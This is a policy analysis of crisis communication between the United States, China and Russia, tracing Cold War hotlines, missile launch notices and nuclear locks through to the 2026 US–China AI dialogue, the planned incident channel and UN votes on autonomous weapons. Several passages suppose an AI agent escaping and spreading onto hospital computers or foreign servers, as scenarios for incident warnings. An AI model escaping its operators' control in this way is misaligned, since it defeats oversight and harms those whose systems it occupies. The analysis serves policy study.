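In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, according to FAS. The agreement requires captains, for example, to stay out of the other navy's formations and to keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. It also established a set of flag signals for ships and an annual meeting for the navies to review incidents. Compliance depends on commanders'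 self-control, according to a paper from JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute.

The meetings outlasted the Cold War. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the American navy complained at the 2016 meeting in Naples about Russian ships and aircraft coming dangerously close to American ones. The two navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic but met in Moscow the next year, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Dangerous encounters still happen. A history reviewed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies since 1972. The reviewer still thinks the agreement reduced tensions. That is plausible, since officers can take a complaint to the other navy before it becomes a dispute between presidents.

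Missile tests are dangerous because, for the first few minutes, they can look like the start of an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and Russia staff day and night.

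Russia kept sending the United States missile launch notices after it suspended New START in 2023. When that treaty expired in February 2026, a Russian military analyst argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* that the exchange remained essential. In August, the United States and 40 other countries urged all states, especially nuclear powers, to give a day's notice of launches, including the missile class, time window, launch area and direction, according to RIA Novosti's *США и еще 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal legally unfounded and muddled, but said it wasn't meant for Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The exchange has therefore continued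 despite the war in Ukraine and the end of New START.

China has had a similar arrangement with Russia since 2009 but none with the United States. It did notify Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so it seems to object more to a standing duty to give notice than to giving notice at all.

A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up a research rocket that Norway had told Moscow about weeks earlier. Nobody had passed the notice on to the crews, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Similarly, a warning about a runaway AI agent would do little good if it sat in a foreign ministry for two days while the agent spread through hospital computers.

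### The calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing has rarely used these lines in a crisis. In 1999, after American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The American ambassador phoned the foreign ministry in Beijing, which took 12 hours to respond. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

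Freeman and McFarland offer three explanations. Chinese leaders suspect that a hotline encourages American patrols near China by making them safer, much as a seatbelt might encourage a speeding driver. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Chinese officials below the top leadership dare not speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

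The defence line worked in the autumn of 2020, when the Chinese military feared that Donald Trump might attack before the election. General Mark Milley used it to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Zhao, a specialist interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), says that China typically favours private, direct messages when it is really worried about escalation. The balloon affair embarrassed Beijing but probably didn't frighten it. If this reading is right, China would answer a call about an AI accident that threatened it but might ignore a call about one that embarrassed it.

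| Channel | What prompts a message | Use in calm periods | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | A leader decides there is an emergency | Hourly tests | Operators on duty day and night |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Ships or aircraft come too close | Annual meetings | The other captain, later the other navy |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Any planned test of a long-range missile | Every test | Centres open day and night |
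| US–China defence line, 2008 | An official wants to talk | Occasional calls | A senior official, after 48 hours' notice |

The launch notices have the clearest trigger. The sender knows whether it is about to fire a missile, so nobody has to judge whether the situation is serious enough, and the other side doesn't have to reply. Yearly tests keep the staff at both ends in practice. The US–China defence line has none of these advantages. Setting up a call takes two days' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

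An agreement's design doesn't fully explain whether it works, though. The U.S. Naval Institute published an argument that various US–China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the Incidents at Sea Agreement work. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that both Cold War navies wanted free movement on the oceans, whereas Washington and Beijing read the law of the sea in opposite ways, so similar wording might produce different results. The two governments' positions are more alike on AI. China trains frontier models too, so an incident line would protect its own activity as much as America's.

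Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a voluntary communication line between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about accidents, thefts of model weights and misuse by criminals. Reports of attacks that one state blames on the other would go through other channels. The two sides would also exchange routine messages to keep the line working. Godek and Elmgren's related proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is modelled on the two countries' regular talks on maritime safety. That precedent is shaky because China cancelled those talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024.

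A line modelled on the launch notices would need triggers that the sender can recognise with little judgement, such as "an AI agent we operate is running on machines we don't control". By mid-November 2026, neither the US nor China had said what would trigger a message on their planned AI incident channel or who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

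### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code kept by a higher authority. The United States developed these locks because it had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft and missiles. Officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), John F. Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

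Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the warheads, and knowing how a lock worked didn't reveal its code. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own. It is hard to say how much the American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders had always tightly controlled their weapons.

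When China asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the weapon and connecting them to its firing system, and officials feared explaining them would teach China too much about American warhead design. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought any country with nuclear weapons should get this kind of help. For a few years in the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories, but the visits stopped around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

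### Securing Russia's warheads after 1991

The most extensive help went to Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, its warheads were spread over four new countries, and the soldiers guarding them often went unpaid. In November 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. This began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which supplied armoured blankets and strong containers for warheads in transit, safer railway wagons, and fences and alarms for storage sites. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia.

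The Russian military did not want Americans inside its warhead depots, so at first it installed the delivered fences and sensors itself. The two sides tested equipment at a centre outside Moscow that held no warheads. Later the Americans could make limited visits to check how Russia was using their money. No theft of a Russian warhead has ever come to light, although Russia's own guards deserve some of the credit. As relations soured, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014.

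### When such transfers succeed

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain this uneven record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons to be safe in 1962 and Chinese weapons to be safe in the 1990s, so that motive alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Ding argues that the outcome also depends on how complicated the technology is. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, but sharing a complicated safety system takes much more practical know-how. Specialists from both countries have to work together for a long time, which could expose secrets, so such transfers need scientists who already know and trust each other and can work out what is safe to discuss.

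American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to build such ties before the Soviet Union fell. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American and Chinese scientists had much less shared history. Ding's account fits these cases well, but there are only a few of them, and money and politics would also explain much of the pattern, since Russia in the 1990s was poor and on friendly terms with Washington.

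For AI, the argument implies that a government could share a safety idea that fits on a page even when relations are poor, but a method that a rival could use only with help from American engineers would first require years of contact. Some of that contact already exists. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* But most of these researchers do not work on companies' secret models.

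### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of joint safety research for four risks. The research might improve the world's best AI or help the rival catch up. It might also expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

| Area | Example | Why the risk is limited | What could go wrong |
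|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | The method only confirms what a state has already claimed | A rival learns about secret hardware, or plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Both sides write down what they already know | States bend the standard to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared research software or a joint computing centre | Plenty of similar tools already exist | A rival uses it to build stronger models |
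| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Measuring a model does not improve it | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

They consider the first two areas less risky than the last two, but don't rule any of them out. They suggest guarding against planted flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find faults. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed one another's territory from the air with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. An instrument for inspecting AI could likewise be built to limit what it shows.

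The favourable rating for verification applies mainly to research. Engineers could develop a compute meter on ordinary chips in a neutral laboratory, and neither government would reveal much. Installing the meter in a working data centre would bring back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors might see the security systems too. Protocols are safe because neither side learns much from a document if both already know everything in it. A shared definition of an incident would still be valuable, since an incident channel cannot work well without one. Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of the four areas and leave the benefits to later research, so their ranking doesn't settle where governments should start.

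Standards for protecting model weights are the closest thing in AI to the nuclear locks. Washington and Beijing would both be safer if criminals could not steal the other's most dangerous model, and they could agree on general methods while keeping their own defences secret. But while the United States had no plan to steal Soviet warheads, American and Chinese spies probably do want to get into each other's AI laboratories, so each government might prefer the other's security to stay a little weak.

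### Two hard cases

Governments often say they would share safety information but not capability information, which can be difficult to do with tests for dangerous abilities. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers use elicitation, which means techniques for getting its best performance. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built it into their products. Anyone who shares a good elicitation technique for a hacking test therefore also shares a way to make models better at hacking.

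Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a hacking test when testers simply ask it to, and 60% when they use a secret technique. If the United States gave China the tasks without the technique, Chinese testers might see 20% and release a model that skilled criminals could push to 60%. Sharing the technique as well would make the safety test more reliable, but it would also reveal a military secret that the Chinese military could use immediately.

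The two governments could avoid part of this problem by sharing some parts of the test and keeping others secret. The software that runs the tests is harmless, and Britain has already published its own, called Inspect. Methods for checking that a test is reliable, such as confirming that the model did not see the questions in training, are also fairly safe to share. The questions themselves could stay secret if one side ran them on the other's model in a sealed computing environment, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes that keep test data private. Sharing even the scoring system alone carries some risk, because a team trying to build a dangerous ability could use the scores to measure its progress.

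The other hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well. This makes it better at following instructions, less likely to give harmful replies and much more useful. When OpenAI tested the method in 2022, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way.

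That method is already public, so no one has to decide whether to share it. But suppose an American company found a way to make AI agents follow instructions faithfully through a month of unsupervised work. The agents would be less likely to get out of control, and businesses and armies would find many more uses for them. If the company gave the method to Chinese developers, it would give up a lead. If American and Chinese researchers had discovered it together, neither country would gain on the other, but the world's most capable AI would still become more capable. A government worried mainly about its rival might accept the joint project, while one worried mainly about AI itself might not want anyone to do the research.

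The nuclear locks had a similar double effect. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to Europe until there were plans to put locks on them, so the locks allowed the United States to station more weapons near the Soviet Union. Reliable locks could also have allowed a Soviet leader to spread his own weapons more widely, but American officials still described the locks to the Soviets.

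## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

American and Chinese leaders have been talking about AI since November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss its risks. By early December 2026 the two countries had publicly agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons and had promised to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel, but they had not agreed to limit anything either of them builds. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, known as readouts. A point that appears in both is much better evidence of agreement than a point in only one.

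### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. The White House called the exchange on AI safety candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. The two governments later discussed a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

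The leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their readouts, both governments stated in nearly the same words that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Human control is a declared principle, and it required little new from the United States because Washington had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. It also covers only the final decision. Software could still detect a supposed missile launch, estimate the chance that it was real and recommend a response, and a president who followed the recommendation within minutes would be complying.

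### Beijing in May 2026 and the September trade talks

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 put AI back on the agenda. The two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two readouts and concludes that the governments meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

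Opinions differed on what the summit had done for AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said it had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stanford's DigiChina project asked a group of specialists the same question, and its introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

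The first AI exchange of Trump's second term was part of a round of trade talks in the United States the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave it one sentence, after a much longer list of points about tariffs and investment. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on creating a channel for communicating about incidents.

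The American proposal for September left out chip export controls. This made agreement easier, because China had complained in Geneva about American restrictions and the two sides could now discuss accidents without settling that dispute. But it also meant the talks did not cover the American policy that most directly affects how fast China can build frontier models.

Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks has a practical advantage, because the trade negotiators had already met eight times, whereas the Geneva group met once. But the AI talks now depend on a tariff truce, which the two presidents extended by only two months in September. If the truce collapsed, China could break off the AI talks, as it did the nuclear talks in 2024. Trade officials are also used to holding things back until they get something in return, which could delay an urgent warning, such as one about a runaway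 AI agent.

### Two versions of the September agreement

After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the White House and China's cabinet, the State Council, each published sentences on AI that match almost line by line. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
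| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two governments therefore agreed on a dialogue and a channel, although they described both only briefly. The names differ partly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept saying AI, and seems to treat the new term as Trump's personal vocabulary. In its Chinese-language report of the November summit, Xinhua used the word for superintelligence when summarising Trump's remarks and the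 ordinary word for AI when summarising Xi's.

A Chinese official might take "SI incident" to mean an accident with a system far beyond today's models, while an American official might mean any serious accident with a chatbot. This difference does no harm in a speech, but it could cause trouble in a list of incidents that each side should report.

The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If they sign it, the two countries will have two channels for handling trouble involving AI, one for accidents and one for military crises. Officials would have to decide which to use if an AI agent of unknown origin appeared in a naval network.

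### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the session. Xinhua's report of that conversation does not mention a meeting of AI officials, though they could have met without announcing it.

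Xi said in Shenzhen that the key was to act on what the two presidents had agreed, and that communication between their teams needed to keep pace. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark may hint that the leaders had moved faster than their officials on an AI dialogue.

The channel seems even less developed. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. This was still true in mid-November, when neither government had announced what would trigger its use or who would staff it. The published text does not require either side to send a warning or answer one.

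An agreement that Washington and Beijing should have a channel for AI incidents does not settle how they would use it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes on a Friday night and starts running on rented servers in Shanghai. The company would first have to tell the American government, which might not learn of it until Monday. An official would then have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing and decide how much to reveal about the agent. The Chinese recipient might need permission from the top leadership to reply, as in earlier crises.

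Bessent spoke of each nation promptly alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models. This works for models that companies run on their own machines, but it works badly for the open-weight models that China's leading developers release. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital in Ohio, Beijing may not know, and the first message would be an American complaint. A Chinese official who expected such complaints might be slow to respond.

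### Bessent's claim about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI to CNBC in three ways, according to Reuters. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

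The first rule would require a human to take part when a drone chooses which truck to hit, while under the third, a general could order an offensive and leave every target after that to software. Either army would accept the third much more easily, because hardly any commander would let a computer start a major operation anyway.

Xinhua's readout doesn't contain any of the three. Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. It presents this general statement as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents agreed. The joint result it reports is a plan of action for the relationship as a whole. The four Chinese officials it names at the meeting are all civilians.

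Xi may still have agreed when Trump raised the matter. Xi's sentence about human control fits Bessent's account, and China had already accepted the nuclear version in Lima. But in Lima the Chinese government itself published the military wording, so the absence of such wording in 2026 suggests that the two sides had not settled on a text. China could deny or reinterpret a promise that only an American official has described. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

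Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti. The measures themselves were still to be decided, and it is hard to tell whether he meant the dialogue, the channel or something new.

### Why each side says it is talking

Bessent has said that talks with China are possible because the United States leads in AI. In New York, he gave another reason for the talks, saying they should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. Ten days later, he told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay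 ahead.

Bessent's remarks are consistent if the main purpose of the talks is to manage a race the United States intends to win. On this view, a warning line is useful because it slows nobody down, whereas a limit on training would give up the advantage that brought China into the talks. Trump has been more explicit, saying when he agreed to the channel in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Lawder and Freifeld report. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI on the same day Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

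Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, said in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which they thought would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient sooner.

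Each side is therefore telling its own public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness. The two accounts can't both be right, but both make the talks easier to defend at home. They also give each side a reason to stop talking if the balance between them changes. If Bessent believes China is talking only because it is behind, he should expect China to lose interest as it catches up.

Chinese officials speak more about principle. The foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 16 November a reporter asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She answered that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive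 circles around it, China News Service reported. China has a material interest in this principle, since such circles could cut it off from chips and customers. It also gives up little by calling for human control as long as it doesn't propose anything that would slow its own developers.

### What kinds of sharing and rule these are

| Date | Outcome | Information to be shared | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
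| November 2023 | Agreement to hold AI talks | None specified | None |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | General views on risk | None |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | None | Declared principle, in both readouts |
| September 2026 | AI exchange in the trade talks | Not made public | None |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue | Views on risks and benefits, with testing methods expected | None |
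| September 2026 | Incident channel | Incident warnings | None until the two sides define what to report |
| November 2026 | Humans in major military decisions | None | Declared principle, reported only by the American side |

The two governments have so far talked about sharing only the two least sensitive kinds of information, incident warnings and testing methods. They have published no commitment to exchange chip counts, training methods, weights or test results for unreleased models. Sharing "best practices" for testing, Bessent's phrase, could mean very little, because two laboratories could explain to each other why it is wise to test a model before release without showing each other any tests.

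None of these outcomes is a reciprocal pledge or a binding limit. The incident channel is the closest to becoming a pledge, but both governments would have to promise to report certain incidents within a certain time. Each could then partly check whether the other kept its promise, because an escaped agent or a stolen model often leaves traces on other people's computers.

### A first step, or a replacement for firmer rules?

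Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China should start with talks between their leaders, much as the nuclear powers had, and work towards firmer international arrangements. On this view, officials need to know one another and use the same terms before they can negotiate limits. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made a similar point about the September summit. He told the Associated Press that its emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

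The Cold War gives this argument some support, since Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and they had been negotiating over tests for years. The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 but have never agreed on any limit on nuclear weapons.

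Talks could also take the place of firmer rules. A president who faces demands for regulation can cite a dialogue with China as proof of action without requiring anything of the companies that build the models. The timing of the September announcement fits this. Trump made it while resisting new guardrails, after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, the article reports. If he thinks the danger is small, he has little reason to treat a warning line as a first step toward anything more.

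The evidence up to December 2026 fits the second view somewhat better, at least for Washington, whose president has said he does not want the rules that a first step would lead to. But a channel could outlast the motives behind it. If the two governments staffed it and their officials spent two years exchanging reports of real accidents, a later president would have better evidence of how dangerous AI is and some idea of whether Beijing reports honestly.

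Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, after agreeing in Shenzhen to draw up their plan of action. A list of incidents to report, with a phone number and a deadline, would take up about one page of that plan.

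## How the three states have voted and negotiated on AI rules

Russia is not part of the American–Chinese dialogue or the planned incident channel. The three governments deal with AI rules together mainly at the United Nations General Assembly, where they vote on resolutions, and in Geneva, where they negotiate over autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human involvement.

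A General Assembly resolution is a declared principle, and voting for one creates no legal duty. Votes are still useful evidence because all governments respond to the same text at the same time.

### Votes in the General Assembly

A committee usually votes on a text first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The tallies in the table are from committee votes, except the one on the scientific panel, which is from the full Assembly.

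| Text | For–against–abstaining | What the three states did |
|---|---|---|
| American draft on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | No vote | United States led, China co-sponsored, Russia did not block it |
| Chinese draft on helping poorer countries develop AI, July 2024 | No vote | China led, United States supported it, Russia did not block it |
| Autonomous weapons, yearly from 2023 | 164–5–8 (2023), 161–3–13 (2024), 156–5–8 (2025) | Russia against each time; United States for, then against in 2025; China abstained in 2023 |
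| Military AI, November 2025 | 166–5–5 | United States and Russia against, China not |
| AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | 115–8–44 | United States and Russia against |
| Members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | United States against, China and Russia not |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 79–57–42 | Russia led, United States against |

In 2024 the United States and China backed each other's UN resolutions on AI. The American draft had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star. Both resolutions were non-binding and covered only civilian AI, which made them easy to support. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also called on Washington to drop its planned restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

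The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. Russia opposed that resolution along with Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, and China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations. Support has stayed high, with 163 states in favour in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

The United States changed sides after Donald Trump returned to office. In 2024 it voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, joined only by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American delegation said the 2025 resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only urged states to keep working on the problem and asked the secretary-general to hold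 a three-day meeting.

The vote on nuclear command is harder to interpret. The resolution asked nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans have the final say over nuclear weapons. The United States voted no, although it had already accepted this principle, most recently with China in Lima. It may have objected to the UN taking up the subject, or to other parts of the text, while still holding to the principle.

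### Declarations at AI summits

Since 2023, a series of summits has produced non-binding declarations that governments can choose to sign, some on civilian AI and others on military AI.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024: AI safety | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025: inclusive AI | Refused | Signed |
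| New Delhi, February 2026: access and benefits | Signed | Signed |
| The Hague, February 2023: military AI | Signed | Signed |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024: military AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026: military AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The American and Chinese governments signed the same text on three of eight occasions. At Bletchley Park in England, they and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The later civilian declarations dealt less with danger and more with spreading the benefits, so their signatures in New Delhi are weaker evidence of shared concern than those at Bletchley.

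Support for international declarations on military AI has shrunk. About 60 countries endorsed the declarations in The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries present did so in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. China did not endorse the Seoul declaration in 2024, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the one in A Coruña.

The British and Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to Bletchley Park or The Hague, so its absence from these lists is weak evidence of its views. Being excluded helps explain why Russian diplomats dislike such meetings.

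### How consensus works in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Even if each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a given paragraph, it would pass only 28% of the time. Drafters therefore tend to soften or cut wording that a determined government opposes.

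The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols, and each member decides which to accept. If the members agreed on a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia or the United States could stay out of it. They still have a reason to block it, because a treaty can make a weapon harder to justify in public, even for countries that never join. It could also make allies reluctant to host or buy the weapon.

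The convention's group of government experts on autonomous weapons met from 31 August to 4 September 2026 for the last session of its three-year mandate. According to Lenta.ru, the *Washington Post* later reported that the United States and Russia had effectively blocked work on a legally binding agreement and had several provisions on human control over AI decisions deleted. The *Post* wrote that the changes came so fast they made smaller delegations dizzy.

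Vadim Kozyulin, the researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's academy who doubts that anyone could verify an AI ban, defended the deletions. He told Lenta.ru that Russia and the United States were trying to remove value judgements from the text and align it with existing humanitarian law, while other experts were diluting it with human rights and ethics. He asked how a treaty could turn respect for human dignity into specific provisions.

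That question about dignity is reasonable, but it's a poor reason to delete provisions on human control. A treaty could, for example, require an operator to approve each target, or limit how long and over what area a weapon may search for one. Armies can follow such rules, and the real objection is probably that the rules would restrict them. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment once, when launching a weapon, but "control" might mean staying able to intervene until the weapon hits something.

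### What China would ban

China's position lies between those of the other two powers and the many countries that want a treaty. In 2018 it told the Geneva meetings that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five features:

- they carry enough force to kill;
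- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they carry out the task whatever the conditions or targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon has all five, and few militaries would want one that did. A drone that selects a truck and destroys it without human approval would be acceptable under this scheme if its operator could call it back. The Pentagon's definition is much broader and covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under that definition, the drone is autonomous even if its operator can call it back.

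A ban based on the Chinese definition would therefore barely restrict China, since its forces could keep building swarms of drones that choose their own targets. The ban might still be worthwhile, because a weapon that nobody can stop would be dangerous to everyone. But China's support for it does not show that China would accept limits on the weapons that armies are buying.

### The November review conference

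The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a legally binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

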